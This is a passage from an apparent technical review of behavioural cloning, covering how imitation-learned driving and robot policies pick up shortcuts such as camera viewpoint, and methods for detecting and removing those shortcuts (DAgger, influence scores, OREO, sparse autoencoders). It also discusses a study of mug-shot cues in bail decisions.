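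With the shortcut weakened, the cars had fewer infractions overall but strayed from the route more often, because they no longer snapped back to the next marker. Unlike the inertia and copycat problems, this shortcut had been useful most of the time, and weakening it exposed errors that it had been correcting.

### Robots that respond to the camera angle

Robot policies can act on the appearance of a scene instead of the instruction they are given. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, instructed three policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three picked up a can of Coke instead. The policies had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many projects. The spoon task came from one project and the can from another. Because each project had its own rooms, cameras and tasks, a policy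 could often select the right task from the scene's appearance, without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues reproduced the effect with a real robot arm and the vision-language-action model π0. They fine-tuned the model on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. The robot succeeded in 20% of trials, and often did the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint instead of the correct one. When they added a third task filmed from both viewpoints to the training data, success on the swapped pairings rose to 75% and the robot stopped doing the wrong task. The viewpoint was a nuisance correlate, because the operators had never used the camera's position to decide what to do.

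A formula shows how strongly the viewpoint gives away the task when two sets of recordings have no viewpoints or tasks in common:

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

$\bar I$ is 1 if the viewpoint reveals the task completely and 0 if it reveals nothing. $C$ measures the variety within the sets as the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks in each set. With one viewpoint and one task per set, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each set, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ is about 0.33. The formula assumes that every task in a set appears equally often from each of its viewpoints.

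More varied demonstrations can make a policy generalize worse if the variation is tied to the task. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. An operator who films every new task from a new angle would therefore add variety but also strengthen the shortcut of inferring the task from the viewpoint.

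### Changing one thing at a time

The *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) benchmark alters familiar simulated tasks in seven ways. The table shows success rates after each change for OpenVLA, an early vision-language-action model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
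| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| Overall | 15.6% | 69.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT performed well under new lighting and backgrounds but failed in two thirds of the trials in which the arm started from a different position. Its fairly high score on reworded instructions is harder to interpret, because a policy that ignores the instruction will do equally well with any wording, as long as the scene alone shows which task to do. Guo and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that such models are largely insensitive to changes in language.

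Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a policy built on a model that also predicts how the scene will change. The policy succeeded in 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the altered ones. π0.5, the strongest earlier policy in the comparison, succeeded in 85.7% of the altered tasks. With new starting positions, the *ΔWAM* policy succeeded in 96.2% of tasks, compared with 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

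Even for this policy, the changes raised the failure rate from 1.8% to 12.2%. The increase may not come from shortcuts, because moving the camera also makes it harder to judge where an object is, and a policy that relies on the right features could still miss it. Swapping the pairings, as Xing and colleagues did, gives better evidence of a shortcut because the robot carries out the wrong task competently.

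General-purpose models have done better on some of these tests. Guo and colleagues chose three LIBERO-Plus tasks in which π0.5 did worst when the camera or the robot's starting position changed. In one of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra put a mug into a microwave 94.8% of the time without help, and 99.6% of the time when the program connecting it to the robot added an operator's corrections to its prompt. Each correction consisted of the model's last output and the robot's position when the operator took over and when they handed back control. A type of failure mostly stopped after two or three corrections, without any retraining.

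Cameras and starting positions are therefore no longer an obstacle for at least one system. But GPT-6 Astra did not learn to control robots mainly by copying robot operators, so its score does not show that cloning has become more reliable. It had more trouble with precise contact. On a task that involved attaching a camera to a tripod, the corrections raised its success rate from 0% to 50%.

### Why nobody notices in time

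A clone that uses these shortcuts does well on held-out tests, and closed-loop tests reveal the problem only if they include cases the shortcuts don't fit. On Jaeger and colleagues' ordinary test routes, the clone that steered toward markers drove better than the one that couldn't. An engineer would have had good reason to choose it and little sign that it might cut a corner.

The clone's confidence may not give a warning either. A clone that has learned only the brake-light rule responds to a fallen branch as it would to an empty road, so if it gives a 98% probability to "do not brake" on the empty road, it gives the same probability when the branch is there. That probability reflects how often the driver did not brake in recordings that look alike to the clone.

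Probabilities are more useful when the recordings show different actions in situations that the clone recognizes as similar. Jaeger and colleagues had a clone assign a probability to each of four target speeds, for example when a traffic light was green but might change. Always driving at the most probable speed led to 1.25 collisions with other vehicles per kilometer. Averaging the speeds according to their probabilities slowed the car when the clone was uncertain and reduced collisions to 0.83 per kilometer. The same method would not have helped the robot with the swapped viewpoints, because each viewpoint in its training data always went with one task and the recordings gave it no reason to be uncertain.

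When a company deploys many copies of one clone, they share the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 drivers each meet a fallen branch, and each has an independent 10% chance of hitting it. About 100 will hit it, almost certainly between 70 and 130. If 1,000 cars instead run the same clone, and there is a 10% chance that it has learned a rule that fails for fallen branches, the expected number of crashes is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. Clones from separate training runs can fail in different ways, as Codevilla and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed, but copies of a single trained network don't have this variety. However, one successful correction can fix all the copies.

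### Would the demonstrator have failed too?

A clone can fail in a case its rule doesn't fit for two reasons. It may have inherited the mistake from the demonstrator, or the demonstrator may handle the case correctly and the clone failed to learn that part of the skill. Suppose drivers who watch brake lights react too late to 20% of fallen branches, and their clone reacts too late to 90%. A perfect copy would still react too late to 20%, so better copying could remove only the other 70 percentage points.

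The camera-angle failures almost certainly come from imperfect copying, since a person asked to put a spoon on a towel would not pick up a can instead because of the camera's position. The driving experiments cannot show how often people fail, because their demonstrators were programs. They do show that a demonstrator that performs well can still provide poor training data. When Nguyen and colleagues limited their program to what the clone could observe, the program's driving score stayed the same, but the clone's score on long routes rose by more than 11 points.

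To separate the two sources for a tacit rule, researchers would have to test the demonstrators and the clone on the same exceptions, for instance by placing unlit obstacles in a driving simulator. Overall accident rates can't replace such a test. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 decisions on a commute are exceptions. People fail in 20 of these and make 200 random slips elsewhere, for 220 errors. The clone fails in 90 but makes only 50 slips elsewhere, for 140 errors. The clone is safer on this road, although it is four and a half times as likely to fail in an exception. On a road with ten times as many exceptions, people would make about 400 errors and the clone about 950.

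## How can inherited rules be detected?

Testing a clone and its demonstrators on the same exceptions works only if someone already knows which cases are exceptions. Engineers often have only the recordings, a trained clone and perhaps a suspicion. The table lists ways to look for inherited rules, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Method | What it requires | Tacit rule | Nuisance correlate | Hidden cue |
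|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare held-out error with closed-loop results | A safe place to run the clone | Usually misses it | Often signals one | Often signals one |
| Add or remove an input | Retraining, or blanking the input | Shows that the clone uses the input | Shows that the clone uses the input | Finds it if the new input supplies the cue |
| Change one cue in a scene | Control of the scene and a suspected cue | Finds it if the demonstrator takes the same test | Finds it if the demonstrator takes the same test | Finds it if the demonstrator takes the same test |
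| Vary the starting state | New demonstrations from chosen starting states | Keeps it without warning | Finds many | Misses it |
| Read the rule out of the clone | Access to the clone's outputs or internal workings | Finds it, but cannot show that the demonstrator used it | Finds it, but cannot show that the demonstrator ignored it | Misses it |
| Trace failures to demonstrations | Training data, network weights and results of runs | Finds it if some demonstrators acted differently | Finds it if some recordings break the link | Misses it |

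### Comparing results

An engineer can check whether the clone's held-out error and closed-loop results agree. They disagreed in the *Grand Theft Auto V* comparison, for example.

Such a disagreement shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, because a nuisance correlate, a hidden cue or ordinary compounding errors could all produce it. A tacit rule may produce no disagreement if the test route contains no exceptions to the rule. Holding out all the work of some demonstrators, as Geva and colleagues did with question writers, can reveal personal habits but not a habit that every demonstrator shares.

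The engineer can also compare the clone's performance with and without one input. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave robot policies an empty instruction and counted how often the policies still completed the task. The table shows success rates with and without the instruction on three sets of simulated tasks.

| Policy | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Spatial tasks |
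|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% → 6% | 92% → 22% | 88% → 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.8% → 12% | 99.2% → 96% | 92.4% → 58% |
| X-VLA | 98.8% → 10% | 98.8% → 60% | 95.6% → 48% |

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the object tasks barely fell when the instruction was left empty, so the scene must have been enough to determine its actions. On the goal tasks, where the same scene can go with different goals, all three policies mostly failed without the instruction. But a fall in success is harder to interpret than a steady score. An empty instruction is unusual, so a policy might fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if it could otherwise have acted correctly from the scene alone.

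Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a robot that learns to fetch a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. The robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl, and then fail when someone takes the bowl away. Moving only the bowl to the other end of the counter would be a more informative test than removing it. If the robot reached for the empty space beside the bowl, that would show it had learned to locate the cup by the bowl.

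Adding an input can reveal a cue that demonstrators used but the training data left out. If adding audio makes a driving model trained by imitation much better at slowing for ambulances, the drivers were probably responding to the siren. This test requires the engineer to think of recording sound.

### How many ordinary tests would it take?

Suppose one case in 200 is an exception, and an engineer tests the clone on randomly chosen cases. The chance that *n* tests include no exception is $(199/200)^n$. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the engineer needs

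$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(199/200)} \approx 598$$

tests, or about 600. A single failure in 600 tests could easily pass for a random slip. Meeting at least three exceptions with the same confidence takes more than 1,200 tests. If the exceptions come in 20 equally common kinds, meeting one particular kind, such as a fallen branch, takes about 12,000.

An engineer who can construct exceptions to a rule needs far fewer tests. If a clone always fails on fallen branches, one test with a branch will reveal the failure, and two or three repetitions are enough to rule out a one-off error. Even if it fails only half the time, five tests have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure.

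### Changing one cue at a time

To construct an exception, the engineer has to know what the rule stands in for. Brake lights stand in for a closing gap, which gives four combinations:

| | Gap closing | Gap steady |
|---|---|---|
| **Lights ahead on** | The rule brakes, correctly | The rule brakes needlessly |
| **Lights ahead off** | The rule fails to brake | The rule keeps going, correctly |

In ordinary traffic, the brake lights of the car ahead are almost always on when it is slowing and off when it isn't, so the driver's rule of watching them works. A tester who knows that the lights and the slowing don't always match can stage the exceptions, for example by disconnecting the lights and having the car slow down. If the tester knows only that the driver watches brake lights, they can switch the lights on and off and see the clone respond, but they can't tell which responses are mistakes.

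Testing the demonstrator on the same pair of scenes shows whether the clone inherited the rule from the driver. If both brake when the lights come on while the gap stays steady, the clone has inherited a tacit rule. If only the clone reacts to a change, such as a billboard coming into view, it has learned a spurious correlation. If only the driver reacts, the clone either cannot observe the cue or has failed to learn it. Human drivers don't respond identically every time, so each driver needs several trials.

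Robot researchers often compare pairs of scenes that differ only in an object's position. Grant and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which small changes of position cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. The operators who recorded the demonstrations would have reached for the object in its new place, so the robots had probably learned a nuisance correlate, namely where objects usually stood.

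### Varying the starting state

A paired test needs a suspect. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, propose a way to search for nuisance correlates without one. Partway through a run, nearly everything correlates with everything else because it all shares the same history. At the start there is much less history, and an experimenter can often choose the starting state. The method has four steps:

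1. Train a network to compress each camera image into a few numbers, each of which ideally describes one thing.
2. Start the system in states drawn at random from the whole possible range, and record what the expert does from each.
3. For each number, look for some part of the starting state that is statistically related both to that number in the first image and to one of the expert's first few actions. If there is none, mask the number.
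4. Train the clone on the numbers that remain.

In symbols, the method keeps observation $O$ if some starting variable $S$ satisfies

$$S_1 \not\perp O_1 \quad\text{and}\quad S_1 \not\perp A_t \ \text{ for some } t \le k$$

The sign $\not\perp$ means "is statistically related to", $A_t$ is the action at step *t*, and *k* is the number of steps within which the expert should react.

For example, the method masks the light on the driver's own dashboard that comes on during braking, because the light in the first image has no connection to the gap and the speeds, which the experimenter sets at random. The method keeps the brake lights of the car ahead because they depend on whether that car is slowing, which also affects what the driver does next.

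Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings, the method will almost surely never mask an observation that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert reacts within *k* steps and uses only observations that reflect the state of the system, and that the causal relationships do not change over time. The method may still keep some observations that the expert does not use but that correlate with the expert's actions. For example, if the billboard stands just before a sharp bend, the car's position affects both whether the billboard is in view and whether the driver slows down, so the method would keep the billboard.

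If a demonstrator's tacit rule relies on brake lights, this guarantee means that the clone keeps them as an input, and nothing shows that they are a shortcut. The method also can't find cues hidden from the learner, since it examines only what the learner observes.

The researchers tested it on two simulated systems, with a control program as the expert. In CartPole, which balances a pole on a cart, a square in the corner of the image changed between red and green according to the expert's last action. In Reacher, which moves a two-jointed arm to a target, the position of a red dot showed the last two control signals. The masked clones did much better than plain clones on both. On CartPole they came close to clones trained with the corner covered by hand. On Reacher a gap remained, probably because the compressed numbers did not separate the dot cleanly from everything else.

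The method needs neither new answers from the expert nor a reward, whereas the mask search of de Haan and colleagues needed one or the other. But it needs new demonstrations from random starting states, some of which would be dangerous on a real road.

### Reading the rule out of the clone

An engineer can run a clone on as many inputs as they like, which is rarely possible with a person. They can record its actions, fit a simpler model to them, such as a weighted sum or a decision tree, and read the rule from that model. Bratko's pole-balancing clones were already small trees or formulas, so he could read their rules directly. A tree fitted to a neural network approximates a model that itself approximates the demonstrator, and it may leave out exceptions that the network handles correctly.

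Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, note that when two inputs are closely correlated, the weights can change a lot from one sample to the next while the predictions hardly change. A regression on ordinary traffic might give most of the weight to brake lights in one sample and to the gap in another. With a clone, the engineer can avoid this problem by generating inputs in which the lights and the gap vary independently.

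Weights are of little use when the input is an image, because a person can't interpret the weight on a single pixel. A saliency map instead highlights the pixels that most affect the output. When Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for a model that estimates age from a photograph, it highlighted almost the whole face, since age affects almost every part of it. A saliency map also doesn't show what kind of change to the highlighted pixels matters. If a map for the driving clone highlighted the back of the car ahead, the clone might be responding to the car's brake lights or to its apparent size, which indicates distance.

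### A cue that nobody had named

Ludwig and Mullainathan developed a procedure for finding cues in images and tested it on judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offense. The judges jailed 23.3% of defendants.

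The researchers trained one model to predict these decisions from the defendant's record, current charge, age and sex, and another to predict them from the mug shot alone. They used 22,696 cases for training and reported results on 9,604 others. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen jailed defendant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen released one, so guessing scores 0.5. Combined, the two models scored 0.780, while the mug shot model alone scored 0.625. By this measure, the mug shot model had about 45% of the combined model's predictive power, and by another measure about 27%. The quarter of defendants with the highest mug shot scores had a detention rate 20.4 percentage points above that of the quarter with the lowest, whereas the rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

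The obvious explanations accounted for little of the variation in the mug shot model's predictions. The researchers fitted a regression to the predictions using sex, age, race, skin tone, ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and people's own guesses about whom the judge would jail. Together these explained 22.3% of the variation.

To find out what else the model was using, the researchers made pairs of faces that differed mainly in the predicted chance of detention. They trained a generator, a network that produces realistic synthetic mug shots. They then started from a synthetic face and changed it step by step in the direction that most raised or lowered the prediction. They used only faces the generator could produce, because without that restriction the result soon stopped looking like a face. In one pair, the predicted chance of detention was 13% for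 one face and 41% for the other.

To avoid reading their own ideas into the pairs, the researchers had other people interpret them. They first checked the procedure with pairs that differed in predicted age. Paid volunteers, told only that the faces differed in some hidden way, picked the older face 97.8% of the time. Another 54 people then looked at detention pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted risk, and learned after each guess whether they were right. They began not much better than chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what differed, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person looked.

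The researchers then trained a new model on cases matched for grooming and skin tone, so that its face pairs would differ in other ways. About 22% of the comments on these pairs described how full or heavy the face was. People who had not seen the pairs rated the real mug shots for both features. The table shows how much of the variation each set of features explained.

| Features | Mug shot model's predictions | Judges' actual decisions |
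|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Both | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Both, plus the features and guesses above | 27.3% | 2.2% |

The right-hand figures are low partly because single decisions are hard to predict. The mug shot model explained only 3.3% of the variation in them. The effects are still sizable in practice. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for those with the heaviest faces than for those with the least heavy. But nearly three quarters of the variation in the model's predictions remained unexplained.

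People who work with judges didn't seem to know about these features. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, and the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned was race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses about individual defendants were about as accurate as the model's predictions. Together, the guesses and predictions explained almost exactly as much as the sum of what each explained alone, so they were probably based on different information.

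This looks like a tacit rule, but the evidence is not conclusive. Judges also hear statements in court and read the police report. The model had access to neither, and the face may correlate with something in them. Adjusting for apparent drug problems, poor mental health and poverty did not remove the effect. In an experiment, volunteers playing the judge saw faces altered at random to look more or less groomed or heavy, with randomly assigned criminal records. They were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced, so these features can influence people's decisions. The researchers did not run this experiment with real judges or ask the judges for their reasons.

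### Looking inside robot policies

Researchers have recently begun to examine robot policies' activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), an early example that Grant and colleagues summarize, reports that fixing the values of selected neurons changed how fast a robot moved and how high it lifted things.

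Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task, then wrote them over its activations in a different scene with a different instruction. The policy π0.5 repeated the movements of the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. If the activations had represented something like "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene. Two other policies repeated the earlier movements only 52.1% and 57.0% of the time. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 centimeters from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block.

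This suggests that the activations contain positions rather than objects, which could explain why moving an object a few centimeters causes failure. But the researchers overwrote the part of the network that generates movements, so it is less surprising that the old movement came with the activations. The policy might still represent the object in an earlier part of the network.

Another approach splits the activations into features that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few features from a large collection. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained one on robot policies and matched its features to a list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper about to close". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was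 true nearly every time the feature was active, and kept the name only if this also held in new episodes. They then forced some features to stay active while the robot worked. In OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 kinds of movement, this raised the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named way from at most 25% to at least 92%.

Such features can distinguish failures that look the same from outside. When a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, the robot may have misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. Ahmed and colleagues' program reports an early closure if the "about to close" feature is active while the "near the bowl" feature is not.

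Researchers disagree about how often such clean features exist. Swann and colleagues (2026) concluded that at most a tenth of the features they found were general and the rest responded to particular scenes or episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to Swann's method, which averaged the activations for each camera frame before looking for features. Grant and colleagues' results partly support that explanation. Averaging across the positions where π0.5 prepares its movements cut its success from 89.9% to 3.3%, though it didn't affect another policy's success. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a robot can complete a task without understanding it in a way that generalizes, so researchers shouldn't assume that its features will separate cleanly.

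For the driving clone, an engineer could put "brake lights ahead" and "gap closing" on the list of concepts, then see which feature makes the car brake when that feature is forced on. This would show what the clone uses, but not whether the driver used it too. Any concept left off the list would stay unnamed.

### Tracing failures to demonstrations

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without retraining it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use them to link a robot's successes and failures to individual demonstrations. For a recorded observation $s$ and action $a$, and an observation $s'$ and action $a'$ from one of the robot's own runs, the influence is

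$$I = -\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s, a)$$

The last factor is the direction in the weights θ that increases the loss on the recorded pair. The minus sign reverses it, because training reduces the loss, and $H^{-1}$ adjusts the step for the curvature of the total loss. The first factor converts that change in the weights into a change in the log-probability of $a'$. A positive $I$ means that giving the recorded pair more weight during training would make the robot more likely to act as it did.

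The engineer runs the robot several times and scores each run 1 for success and −1 for failure. For each demonstration, the program adds up its influence on the actions in a run, multiplies the total by the run's score and averages the results over all the runs. Suppose a demonstration has a total influence of 0.3 on a failed run and 0.1 on a successful one. Its average is (−0.3 + 0.1)/2 = −0.1, so it probably did more harm than good.

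In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The demonstrators slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it into place in the rest. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable and which the robot could not see. The robot slid the bin in all 25 trials and failed every time. When the researchers retrained it on demonstrations chosen using the scores, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Sliding resembles a tacit rule because the demonstrators used it and it usually works. But the researchers chose it deliberately, and a third of the demonstrations showed an alternative. If everyone had slid the bin, there would have been no better demonstrations to favor.

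In another experiment, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with a certain background color, which was irrelevant to the task. The first policy often pulled horizontally because the background was white, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. After the researchers removed the demonstrations with the worst scores, success rose to 84%. A competing method, which trained a classifier to tell successful from failed runs, attributed the failures to the book on top instead of the background.

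The scores show which demonstrations are harmful but not why, so a person still has to notice what those demonstrations have in common. Computing the scores for a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. The scores also depend on runs that include exceptions. Agia and colleagues used 25 runs in each experiment with the real robot, but they had set up the difficult conditions themselves. If one case in 200 is an exception, 25 ordinary runs have only a 12% chance of including one.

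### When nobody knows what the rule stands for

Engineers who don't know a rule's purpose can partly make up for this with records of outcomes. Suppose an engineer has never thought about the gap between cars but has a log of near-collisions. If the brake lights ahead were off in 70% of the near-collisions but in only 5% of ordinary stops, the near-collisions with the lights off are the ones to examine, and videos of them should soon show what the driver missed.

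Researchers can train one model to predict what the demonstrator does and another to predict the outcome, then look at where the predictions conflict. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues modeled both judges' decisions and defendants' behavior, and concluded that a key problem is that judges respond to noise as if it were informative. In their simulation, decisions based on predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without more crime.

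Ludwig and Mullainathan used outcomes to ask whether the face might simply be a good guide to risk. An increase of one unit in predicted risk of rearrest raised the judges' detention rate by 0.6103, and an increase of one unit in the mug shot score raised it by 0.6963. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, one unit of the mug shot score should correspond to

$$\frac{0.6963}{0.6103} \approx 1.141$$

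units of actual risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to only 0.6127. The judges were therefore reacting to the face almost twice as strongly as its link with rearrest would justify, and the researchers tentatively conclude that this is an error. The check covers everything the model used in the face, not grooming or heaviness in particular.

Outcome data also have gaps. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have been rearrested if released. For risk to explain the judges' behavior, its link to defendants' faces would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants as among released ones, which Ludwig and Mullainathan consider implausible. Rearrests also depend on the police, who may react to faces too. A log of near-collisions is similarly incomplete because it records when the driver should have braked and did not, but seldom when the driver braked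 for no reason.

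## Which remedies remove an inherited rule, and at what cost?

Most remedies treat the demonstrator's actions as correct. They can therefore stop a clone from braking at a billboard the driver never noticed, but they have more trouble stopping it from braking in response to brake lights, which the driver does watch. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | Tacit rule | Nuisance correlate | Hidden cue | Main cost |
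|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert corrections | Keeps it wherever the expert follows it | Removes it | Helps if the expert knows the cue | The expert's time |
| Selection by outcomes | Can remove it if some demonstrators did better | Can remove it | Little help | Trials that include exceptions |
| Staged demonstrations | Can remove it if the demonstrator handles the exceptions | Removes it | Little help | Someone must know what to stage |
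| Hiding objects in training | Mostly keeps it | Weakens it | No help | Longer training, worse results on some tasks |
| Recording gaze | Keeps it, and may strengthen it | Weakens it | No help | Eye tracking |
| Asking what matters | Depends on the answer | Removes it if the answer is right | Can show that an input is missing | A few minutes per task |
| Reinforcement learning | Can remove it | Can remove it | Teaches the clone to manage without the cue | Practice and a sound reward |
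| Training on reasons | Untested | Promising for language models | No help | Writing good reasons |

### Asking the expert again

DAgger removes a nuisance correlate because the clone's own mistakes break the correlation. In the invented recordings, the rule of braking when the dashboard light is on matched the driver in 248 of 250 frames. Suppose a clone that follows this rule drives for another 250 frames without braking, so the light stays off, and the driver labels 50 of those frames "brake". The rule is wrong in all 50, and its agreement with the driver over both sets falls from 99.2% to 89.6%, which gives a policy that looks for pedestrians a clear advantage.

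Corrections work less well on the rule about the brake lights of the car ahead. Suppose the clone approaches a fallen branch that the driver would not have reacted to until it was close. The driver labels the first few seconds "do not brake" and only the last moments "brake". Retraining on these labels reinforces the rule, and the clone may learn to brake too late. A driver who labels a video at leisure might notice the branch sooner than on the road, but the method does not ensure this.

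The guarantee that Ross and colleagues prove for DAgger has the same limit. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, then after enough rounds DAgger finds a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the cost of the expert's policy, and $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average disagreement with the expert that any single available policy could achieve over the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$. A better network can shrink the middle term, but the expert's cost remains. If the expert's rule causes one crash in every thousand trips, the bound does not guarantee that the learner will crash less often.

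The expert also has to label every situation the learner reaches. The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each, which is roughly 50 minutes of play at five decisions a second. With an earlier method, which mixed the policies from successive rounds at random, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the *Super Mario Bros.* experiment, each round added 5,000 examples, or 100,000 over 20 rounds. A planning program could label them all, but a person would find the work tedious.

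Takeover methods reduce this work by letting the expert decide when to step in. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) points out that people correct poorly when they can't control the car, because they respond late and then overcorrect. In the paper's method, the expert watches the learner drive, takes over when something goes wrong, and hands control back after recovering. The program treats the learner's driving as good enough when the expert doesn't take over, the situation that prompted a takeover as bad, and the expert's recovery as nearly the best possible. A car learned collision avoidance from scratch with about a minute of expert control.

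Treating silence as approval is efficient, but it can reinforce a tacit rule. Suppose the car needs to start braking three seconds before it would reach a fallen branch, and a supervisor who watches for brake lights takes over with one second left. The program counts the moments just before the takeover as bad, but it counts most of the two seconds when the car should already have been braking as good enough.

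### Choosing by results

Methods that select by outcome can reject a rule that the expert would defend. These methods include the mask search that used episode returns and the scores that linked demonstrations to failed runs. For example, when sliding a recycling bin became unreliable, demonstrations in which people had lifted it scored higher.

Removing failures from a dataset may not remove an inherited rule when the situations where it fails are rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recorded trips come from drivers who watch only brake lights, and 100 from drivers who also watch the gap. One trip in 100 includes an unlit obstacle, and the drivers who watch only brake lights have a near-collision with it every time. Deleting these near-collisions removes nine trips and raises the share from drivers who also watch the gap from 10.0% to 10.1%, which would hardly change the clone.

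Only ten trips in this example include an obstacle, and one of them ended well. The engineer would have to give that trip much more weight or record more like it.

### Staging the exceptions

Engineers can also record new demonstrations in which the cue does not predict the right action. For the robot that had used the camera angle to choose its task, this meant filming one task from both viewpoints. For brake lights, engineers could place unlit obstacles on a test track and record drivers who brake for them in time.

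In the earlier calculation of description lengths for the invented commute, learning to recognize a fallen branch became worthwhile at about 36 examples, and the recordings contained ten. This suggests that staging 26 more would have the same effect as recording 26,000 more ordinary decisions. Covering all 20 kinds of exception would take 520 staged examples.

Staging an exception works only if someone has thought of it and the demonstrator handles it correctly. An engineer could warn the driver about the branch, but a driver who knows where it is may brake before the camera can see it. The clone doesn't receive the warning, so it may learn to brake for whatever was visible at that moment.

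### Hiding whole objects during training

When engineers can't collect new recordings, they can change how the clone learns from the ones they have. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) introduce OREO, a method that randomly hides whole objects during training so that the clone cannot depend too much on any one of them.

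OREO first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a list of 512. Parts of the image that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the clone trains, the program picks each code with probability one half and blanks out every grid cell that has it.

Standard dropout, by contrast, blanks out each unit independently. If an object covers ten units, dropout at the same 50% rate would hide all ten about once in 1,000 times ($0.5^{10}$), so the clone could nearly always still detect the object. If the ten units share a code, OREO hides the whole object half the time.

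Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score, the average rose from 73.2% with plain cloning to 105.6% with OREO. The median rose less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the average gain. A simpler method, hiding random blocks of the image features, averaged 91.7%. OREO did worse than plain cloning in some games, including Asterix, where the score fell from 292 to 181.

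They also trained driving clones on 150 demonstrations from CARLA, the driving simulator. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Plain cloning | Dropout | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 75.0% | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| Make one turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Navigate a route | 16.9% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Navigate with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% |

OREO needs no further help from an expert, no reward and no practice, but it works only on images, and in these experiments it increased training time from three hours to six. With only five demonstrations of each game, it did not outperform the simpler methods, because the network that assigns codes had too little data. Park and colleagues say that OREO does not work out what causes what, and that the clone will still copy any bad actions in the demonstrations.

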